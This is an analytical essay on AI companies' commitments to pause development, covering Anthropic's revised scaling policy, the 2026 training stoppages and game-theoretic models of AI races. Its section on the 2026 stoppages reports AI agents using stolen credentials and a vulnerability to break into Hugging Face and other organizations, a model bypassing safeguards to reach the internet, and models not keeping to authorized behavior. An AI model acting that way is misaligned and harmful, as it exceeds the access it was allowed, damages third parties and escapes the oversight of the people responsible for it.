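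Anthropic did accept new reporting duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve such a report. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification gave outsiders nothing new to rely on. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, still has the appendix on competitors.

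### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

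Even if that is true, Anthropic could have kept its promise under the old policy and used the escape clause once a careless competitor caught up. Williams and Freund object that this option would have tempted the company to argue that its own model added little to the risk, even when that was false. The objection is fair, but it also applies to version 3.0, since Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its competitors. The new policy adds a published argument and the approval of two oversight bodies, but it gives up the alarm that an actual pause would have raised. Williams and Freund doubt that a report conceding unacceptable risk while defending a model's release would provoke the same reaction.

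In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also argued that some safeguards may be beyond any single firm. It cited the research organization RAND, which judges that SL5, its highest grade of security for model weights, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. For the coming thresholds, version 3.0 recommends a lower level, roughly SL4, which Williams and Freund identify with the old ASL-4 standard. Even SL4 may be out of reach at the speed Anthropic wants to work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

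But a company that can't build a safeguard can still stop, and the old promise was meant for that case. The difficulty of the safeguards shows that the promise would have been hard to keep. The conclusion that Anthropic should not keep it also depends on the previous premise, that pausing alone does more harm than good.

Anthropic's remaining reason is that hard commitments distorted its work. It had expected its thresholds to provide clear warnings that it could take to governments and other companies, but test results were often ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Williams and Freund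 point out that the company also had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so would lead to burdensome safeguards or a pause.

According to its own log, Anthropic decided on February 10, 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of its junior researchers. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of a misaligned model to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped this threshold and kept only a much higher one. The record doesn't show whether Anthropic did this because nobody could reliably judge when the threshold had been crossed or because it wanted to avoid the obligation.

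Hard commitments also did some good. Anthropic credits the RSP with making it build the ASL-3 classifiers, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the RSP. In his view, such requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and distort a company's judgment when they are neither. This is a stronger argument for setting better goals than for removing the promise to stop, which was meant to apply if the company missed its goals.

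Anthropic has met some of the non-binding goals that it now publishes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6, almost three months early, the company completed an automated way to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards that does at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to look for them. But Anthropic sets these goals and grades itself on them, and it has not promised to stop if it misses one.

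### Was a pause ever the point?

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He developed the idea for them with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The other aims he lists are to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these aims needed an ironclad commitment. He also points out that the early proposals included escape clauses.

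Karnofsky's earlier writing mostly supports his account, including the escape clause he suggested in his Carnegie primer. But he was describing what the designers hoped to achieve, not what Anthropic told the public. Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was acting unilaterally. A commitment still binds the company that made it, even if carrying it out was not the goal. Karnofsky himself wishes the original policy had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct that impression. Some safety advocates have since lost trust in the company's promises.

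There is no clear case of Anthropic crossing one of its thresholds without the required safeguards and carrying on. It had said from the start that the policy would change, and it announced this change openly. But its leaders withdrew the promise when they thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next demanding thresholds within two years, and they expected that keeping it would then mean a long pause. This is the difficulty that Schelling identified in commitments generally, except that Anthropic reconsidered before the trigger occurred instead of after. A promise does little to bind a developer that can cancel it in advance, even if the developer never technically breaks it.

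### The stoppages of 2026

Karnofsky also doubted that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their most valuable work, though mostly for reasons other than such a policy.

| What stopped | What set it off | Required by a published commitment? | Known cost | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
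| OpenAI, August: some training of its latest models | A break-in by its own agents | Unclear | Two weeks of training, and a longer wait for its largest run | Yes |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of most of its capable models | A model reached the internet without permission | No commitment cited | A "competitive cost" that OpenAI did not quantify | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns among its researchers | No commitment cited | A planned October release | Unclear |
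| Anthropic, summer: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Not by the RSP's thresholds | Several weeks of some training | The training pause did |
| Anthropic, November: pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | No commitment cited | At least six weeks, and more than 100 staff moved | Not before January |

In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the break-in among the year's incidents. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28.

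OpenAI's pause on Astra is the stoppage most closely connected to a published trigger, the "critical" level at which the company's Preparedness Framework requires a halt. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. It formally designated Astra as critical on September 1 and began releasing it to selected customers on September 3. On a strict reading, OpenAI had no obligation to stop until September 1, and the required halt would have ended immediately if the company had already specified the safeguards needed to end it. On a more generous reading, OpenAI saw the trigger coming and stopped early. In either case, OpenAI chose the date of the assessment, so it could finish preparing before the obligation began.

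The September pause was broader. Business Standard reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from this condition when the pause should have ended, and Business Standard gives no end date.

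Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the halt to safety concerns among the company's researchers and reports that OpenAI spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. This was a problem with the model's conduct, which can worsen without any increase in capability, whereas the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt depends on capability.

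Anthropic reported similar trouble on July 30, when it announced that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found Claude breaking into three organizations, according to KTVU. In a post on August 31, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which it trains models, for several weeks. No threshold in version 3.0 of the RSP could have required these measures, because Anthropic had removed all mention of cyber operations from the policy in February. Williams and Freund noted the removal at the time and guessed that the company no longer expected cyber risks to lead to catastrophe.

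Anthropic announced its largest delay on November 30. Amodei said in an essay that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes him as saying Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

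The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur. In return, it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial given how close together the leading US companies are. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public that month, and Reuters reported its shares up about 10 percent on the day, though many other factors affect a single day's price.

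In the same essay, Amodei introduced a new conditional commitment. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. He hopes the wait will slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which then do the same. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic's period might grow. If a new frontier model arrived every four months, Anthropic would be unable to use its best model for this research about 12 percent of the time, though it could keep using the previous one.

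The length of this wait is clear, but Anthropic decides whether a model counts as advancing the frontier, and the research happens in private. Outside evaluators could check both that decision and the research. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that the leading laboratories have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

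### Published triggers and discretion

When a company stops because a published trigger has occurred, outsiders can compare its action with the condition, which gives them evidence about whether it will keep its next promise. If it stops at its own discretion, it shows that it is sometimes willing to make a sacrifice, but outsiders have to guess when it will stop again and for how long. Of the 2026 stoppages, only OpenAI's in August was plausibly a response to a published trigger.

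The companies have taken less demanding steps when published triggers were met. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. In November 2026, it may also have reached one of the RSP's triggers. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic announced it had activated part of the policy, without specifying which part. According to Reuters, METR found that same month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is close to the pace at which Anthropic would call a model highly capable, although METR may not have measured against the 2018 to 2024 baseline.

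Even if that was the trigger, it may not have required the November delay. Anthropic would have had to delay only if it had a clear lead or if all its close competitors could make a strong case for their own safety. Amodei presented the delay as the company's choice, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that either condition applied.

There is a good case for discretion over when to stop. Most of these stoppages followed models breaking into other organizations or escaping their restrictions during training and testing. The companies' published triggers mostly concerned how much a model could help someone build a weapon, carry out an attack or speed up AI research. A company that stopped only when a listed capability appeared might have kept going through the summer of 2026. This supports Anthropic's complaint that rigid lists leave out dangers nobody foresaw.

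But outsiders see discretion mainly when a company decides to stop. They don't know how often a company has had a similar scare and carried on. KTVU reports, for instance, that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Even a visible delay can have several motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei has cited holding back Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of costly restraint. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, but thinks that in several of them other considerations had forced the company to act as it did.

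In his November essay, Amodei also makes a much broader promise than the 14-day wait. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends only on what Anthropic believes, whereas the 2023 promise depended on whether specified safeguards were in place at specified levels of capability, which Anthropic had to assess and report on. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would recognize that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop.

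## If one developer stops alone, do its rivals slow down?

If Anthropic one day kept Amodei's promise to stop, its rivals could slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to win its customers. Models of AI races suggest that they would often slow down, but only a little. Most of the benefit would come from Anthropic no longer adding to the danger itself. But these models assume that every developer already knows how dangerous AI is, so they leave out the main argument for stopping alone, which is that it might convince people who don't.

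### Why races make developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

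A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model has no separate prize for winning, so enmity measures how much a team gains from being first.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, but do know that it lies somewhere between 0 and *µ*. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. However, with *n* teams, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its carelessness makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the loss balance when

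*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The more a team gains from being first, the less safety it chooses. For example, if *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a team that quits alone, but their formula implies that the others would take more care, and that the effect is larger when there are fewer teams. If one of five teams leaves, the remaining four become slightly more careful, and the probability of disaster falls from 80 to 75 percent. If one of three leaves, it falls from 67 to 50 percent. If one of two leaves, the other has no rival and takes every precaution.

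Quitting may benefit the team that quits. In a race of three teams with an enmity of 0.5, a team gets a payoff of about 0.44 by racing and 0.5 by quitting, because the other two then choose complete safety. A developer that cares only moderately about being first might therefore be willing to quit. At an enmity of 1, a team that quits gets nothing, because only its rivals can succeed and their success is worth nothing to it.

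Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same parameters as before (*µ* and *e* both 1), the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. Teams take more risks when they know they are weak or the race is close. This could be a drawback of stopping publicly, since a developer that halts because its model has become dangerous may show its rivals which methods work, and so how close they are themselves.

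### A shared danger and a contest for a prize

The formula treats precaution as a choice that each team makes once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers work. In the model, three identical labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

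Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, uses 5 percent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. A lab that devotes half its computing power to capability research finishes the takeoff period in 18 months. If it halves that share, the time rises to about 22 months rather than doubling to 36, because its computing power doubles every six months and a slower lab therefore has more of it when it reaches each stage.

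At every moment there is some danger that the AI causes a catastrophe or escapes control. Gan gives the danger at time *t* as

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × *e*^(−*S*)

where *F* is how capable the AI is and *S* is how much safety researchers have learned. The *h* term is the danger of having such a system at all, and the *k* term is the danger of moving to a more capable one. A year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay gives researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs the period in which dangerous systems exist. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the "value of a month".

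The labs share this danger, because a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. They also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning it. Each lab maximizes

*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*Πp* + *B*)

The first factor is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, where *H* is the average of the three labs' accumulated danger. The second discounts the payoff for arriving later, at time *T*. In the brackets, *Π* is the prize, *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the lab keeps either way. In Gan's baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

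A lab should accept another month of delay only if the value of the month exceeds what the lab gives up. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone, no lab loses ground to another. Delay then costs them only 0.25 percent a month in discounting. A lab that slows down on its own also loses ground in the contest, and it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan shows that it will accept another month only if the month is worth

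*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs this comes to about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

The labs therefore race. They spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, complete the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would best serve their joint interests, they may spend only 0.06 percent on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent. If every lab also had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the probability would be 54 percent with racing and 4.1 percent under a common rule.

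Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also set how strongly the contest rewards speed so that labs in the model spend 50 percent on research, rather than estimating it. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing this hard. It is more useful for comparing what one lab achieves by slowing down with what a rule for all labs would achieve.

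### How the other labs respond

When one lab slows down a little, the others become more likely to win the prize, and this affects them in two opposite ways. With more than two labs, each remaining lab is closer to an even chance of winning, where extra speed improves its odds the most. But it also expects to gain more than before, so a further improvement adds proportionally less to its payoff. Gan shows that in a race between equals, the rivals slow down if

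*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

and speed up if the ratio of the prize to what each lab keeps anyway is smaller than this.

With two labs, the right-hand side is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three labs, it is 3 × 1 = 3. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times *B*, so the two effects cancel and the rivals do not respond to a small change. With four labs, the right-hand side is 8, and the same prize would give rivals a reason to speed up, although in Gan's baseline four labs are already racing as fast as they can. The direction of the response therefore depends on the size of the prize and the number of serious competitors, and nobody has measured either well for the AI industry.

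The condition applies only to small changes. If a lab nearly drops out, its two rivals each have close to an even chance of winning. In Gan's baseline, they then gain less from extra speed than before, so they slow down slightly.

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab holds back | Catastrophe if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
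| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one lab limiting itself achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Little of this comes from the rivals slowing down. In the most extreme case, they cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 percent, which by Gan's formula delays them by only about two months. If they had not responded, the probability of catastrophe would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent, because one lab had almost stopped adding to the danger. The rivals' response accounts for only 4 points of the total 18-point drop.

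In Gan's baseline, a lone pause makes everyone considerably safer. This counts against one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge, that pausing alone could make the world less safe. But Gan assumes that the labs are equally dangerous, while Anthropic was describing a careful developer that pauses while careless ones continue. If the careful lab contributed a tenth of the danger instead of a third, its pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to about 71 percent before its rivals responded. The world might also lose any safety research that lab would have shared.

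The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep to it throughout. Real companies can watch a rival stop, wait a month and decide again, so experiments in which people race round by round are a useful check on the model.

### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 of them finished. They paired participants as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

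From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

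The payoffs suggest how a rival should respond when only one player holds back. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds, and one player is certain to choose Safe every time. The other expects 59 units if it also always chooses Safe, about 99 if it chooses Unsafe once, and about 12 if it always chooses Unsafe. One Unsafe round is enough to win, and more of them mostly add risk. So in this game, a player who holds back will probably lose but gives the rival much less reason to be reckless.

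Participants did not know what their opponents would do, and they chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group. Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses held up. Participants took about as many risks at a 90 percent maximum as at 60 percent, and their general willingness to gamble, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices. The main findings come from exploratory analyses of 338 participants, so they need confirmation.

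In those analyses, participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if their opponent had just chosen it. This suggests that people reciprocate restraint as well as risk. However, in another statistical model that allowed some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, the estimate was less than half as large and was not quite statistically significant. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than responses to an opponent.

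The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

If both findings hold, they are fairly encouraging about how rivals respond. When a player holds back, the rival has just seen a Safe move and is probably ahead, and each of these makes the rival more likely to play Safe. The player who held back is now behind and faces the pressure to take risks. If a developer stopped alone, its own resolve might therefore weaken before its rivals became more reckless. But the experiment is a poor guide to a real race, because the players were competing for £2, could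 not announce commitments, and risked only their own earnings.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Humans averaged 56 percent.

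The models also differed in how they responded to their rivals. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it predicted very little about what GPT-5-nano did. Opus 5 responded almost entirely to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, except when its instructions described it as fairly tolerant of risk. It then took more risks when it was ahead.

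These results provide little evidence about how rivals respond when one developer stops alone, because the models raced against copies of themselves and seldom met a rival with a different approach. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues describe all their findings as exploratory.

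### Stopping as an alarm

A company that gives up a lot of money to stop may persuade governments and rivals that the danger is real. The models leave this effect out because the developers in them already know how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and changing opinions could matter more than anything else a company achieves by stopping alone.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much labs would slow down if they learned that the risk was higher. In another version of the model, racing at the same speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, and a lab accepts a month of delay if it is worth 1.7 percent. If the labs then discovered that the real probability was 75 percent, each month of delay would be worth almost five times as much to them, while the prize would stay the same. Gan does not make this calculation, but the paper's figures imply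 that the labs would cut their research from 50 percent of their computing power to about 3 percent or less without any rule. Gan also notes that in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high.

A lone stop would have this effect only if several things were true:

- Other people can see that stopping is expensive.
- They conclude that the company has found a danger, and not that it had some other reason to stop.
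- They think rival companies' systems have the same problem.
- They are able and willing to do something about it.

By this standard, Anthropic's November 2026 delay was a weak alarm, because investors seemed unworried and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

People may doubt the motives behind even a very expensive stop. They may take it for weakness if the company was already behind or short of chips, since it then had less to lose. They may take it for marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to develop also implies that it is powerful. Or they may suspect the company of trying to lock in a lead by pausing and lobbying for rules that would take its rivals years to satisfy. A leading company can more easily answer the charge of weakness, but it is more open to the suspicion that it is protecting its lead.

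A company's decision to stop is stronger evidence of danger if the company is unlikely to stop for other reasons, such as commercial trouble or publicity. Suppose a government official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company has found a serious danger, and an 80 percent chance that it would stop if it had. If the company would stop only 5 percent of the time without finding one, then seeing it stop should raise the official's estimate of the danger to 80 percent. If it would stop 40 percent of the time without finding one, the estimate should rise only to 33 percent. A company known for dramatic warnings will therefore find it harder to convince officials that a danger is real.

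Evidence of danger would do more to persuade rivals to slow down than the sacrifice a developer makes by stopping. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been consistently candid. Few people outside the board were convinced that this justified dismissing him, and he was back within days. A company that stopped without explaining why could expect similar disbelief. It would be more convincing if outside testers had confirmed the problem and the company could show that it had tried and failed to fix it. Rivals might still claim that their own methods were safer, so the testers would ideally examine rival models as well.

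Publishing that evidence would also be risky, because the details could help others build the same thing. The company could reduce this risk by showing the details only to government testers and rival developers, but legislators and the public would then have to trust what the testers told them.

Even people who accept the warning may not act on it. The participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent knew exactly how dangerous their choices were, yet took about as many risks as those who faced 60 percent. Governments can do more than a rival because they can impose a common rule, but they usually act slowly. Meanwhile, the company that stopped would lose revenue, and some of its researchers would probably leave for competitors that were still building.

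Even a modest chance that stopping alone would lead governments to act could justify it. In Gan's illustrative figures, the probability of catastrophe is 57 percent if one lab stops almost completely and 6 percent under a rule that applies to all labs. A one in ten chance that the stop led governments to impose such a rule at once would therefore lower the probability by about 5 percentage points, slightly more than the 4 points from rivals slowing down voluntarily.

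## When does a promise to stop if others stop hold?

Once its rivals have stopped, a developer that promised to stop too can still race ahead. It will keep its promise if racing ahead would leave it worse off, either because the danger outweighs what it could gain or because its rivals would notice and start racing again.

### Which game are developers playing?

In the example of Alder and Birch, Birch's promise held without enforcement if racing alone was worth 2, but needed enforcement if it was worth 4. Researchers have tried to work out what determines the value of racing alone in practice.

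*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps the baseline pace still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

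Suppose one country keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, the other raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also pays *c*. It gains by doing so if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, neither country wants to be the only one to accelerate, and the game is an assurance game. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and the cautious country wins a quarter of the time, the dividing line is a cost of 2. Despite the title of their report, Abraham and colleagues leave open which side of the line the real race is on.

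*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, takes a firmer position. Building nothing is worth 0 in its model, winning the race with a controllable AI is worth *W*, and losing to a rival's controllable AI is worth −*W*. Whoever wins loses control of the AI with probability *q*, which is worth −*D* to everyone. A developer that builds while its rival pauses therefore expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. It does better to pause as well if this is below 0, which happens when

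*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is a 10 percent chance of losing control. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless that chance is well above 50 percent. In this model, the line is at 50 percent only for someone who thinks losing control is as bad as winning is good.

The two models are more similar than their titles suggest. If a cautious country has almost no chance of winning, and the gap between winning and losing is 2*W*, RAND's condition for a prisoner's dilemma becomes *W* > *c*. The essay's condition is (1 − *q*)*W* > *qD*. Both conditions compare the prize for racing alone with the danger of doing so, so the dispute is mostly about how large the danger is relative to the prize.

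The essay reports that Amodei and Elon Musk, who leads xAI (now SpaceXAI), have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, and that Altman and Hassabis have said only that it is not zero. It concludes from the executives' own estimates that cooperation should be possible. That depends on how much they value winning. One reader replied that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to cure aging might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. Someone who values winning that highly could be in a prisoner's dilemma even at a 30 percent risk of disaster.

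Developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose both think that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the risk at 15 percent and the other at 3 percent. The more worried developer would keep a promise to stop. The other expects to gain 0.7*W* by racing while its rival waits, so it would break its promise, and the more worried developer has no reason to stop if it can foresee this. The promise therefore holds only if even the least worried developer fears losing control enough to keep it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and list this among the limits of their model.

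Both models also imply that the danger can give developers reason to keep a joint stop, but that a developer should race if its rival is racing, however great the danger (short of certain disaster in the essay's model). This is because in RAND's model both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, and in the essay's model developers face the same chance of disaster whoever wins. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab adds its own share of the danger and removes that share by stopping.

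Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. Suppose each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, they can sustain restraint as long as the smaller returns are higher when both hold back than when both race. If AGI is likely to arrive right away, the threat is a weak deterrent, because there may be no later rounds to carry it out in. So a promise that would hold while AGI is distant could fail when it is close, unless by then the danger outweighs the value of winning.

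### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Companies might count only the profits they would lose if everyone on Earth died, rather than counting those deaths as a loss nine times the value of winning. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends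 both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold reaches their level of capability.

While there is no disaster, a firm with capability *A*ᵢ and a rival with capability *A*ⱼ earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ)

A firm's progress raises its profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's profits at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

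Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of plans. In the *racing* plan, both firms develop at full speed in every situation. The *pacing* plan depends on where the firms stand:

- If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it. They then advance along it at speed *g*.
- If they are level and above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting would cost more than racing.
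- If one is ahead, the follower races to catch up. The leader chooses when to stop and wait for it, which may be at once, later or never.

Pacing can therefore require the leader to give up its lead. In return, the rival will slow down too once they are level.

### The two cutoffs

The simplest case is a constant hazard, *λ*, which applies whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose that *g* is 0.5, *α* − *β* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.08, with time measured in years. If both firms race from the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year until disaster strikes. The value of this to each firm, as a multiple of its current annual profit, is

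1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1 / (0.03 + *λ*)

If both pace along the threshold, their profits grow half as fast, but there is no danger. The value is then

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1 / 0.055 ≈ 18.2

The two values are equal when the hazard is 0.025, or about 2.5 percent a year. The discount rate cancels out, so in general joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

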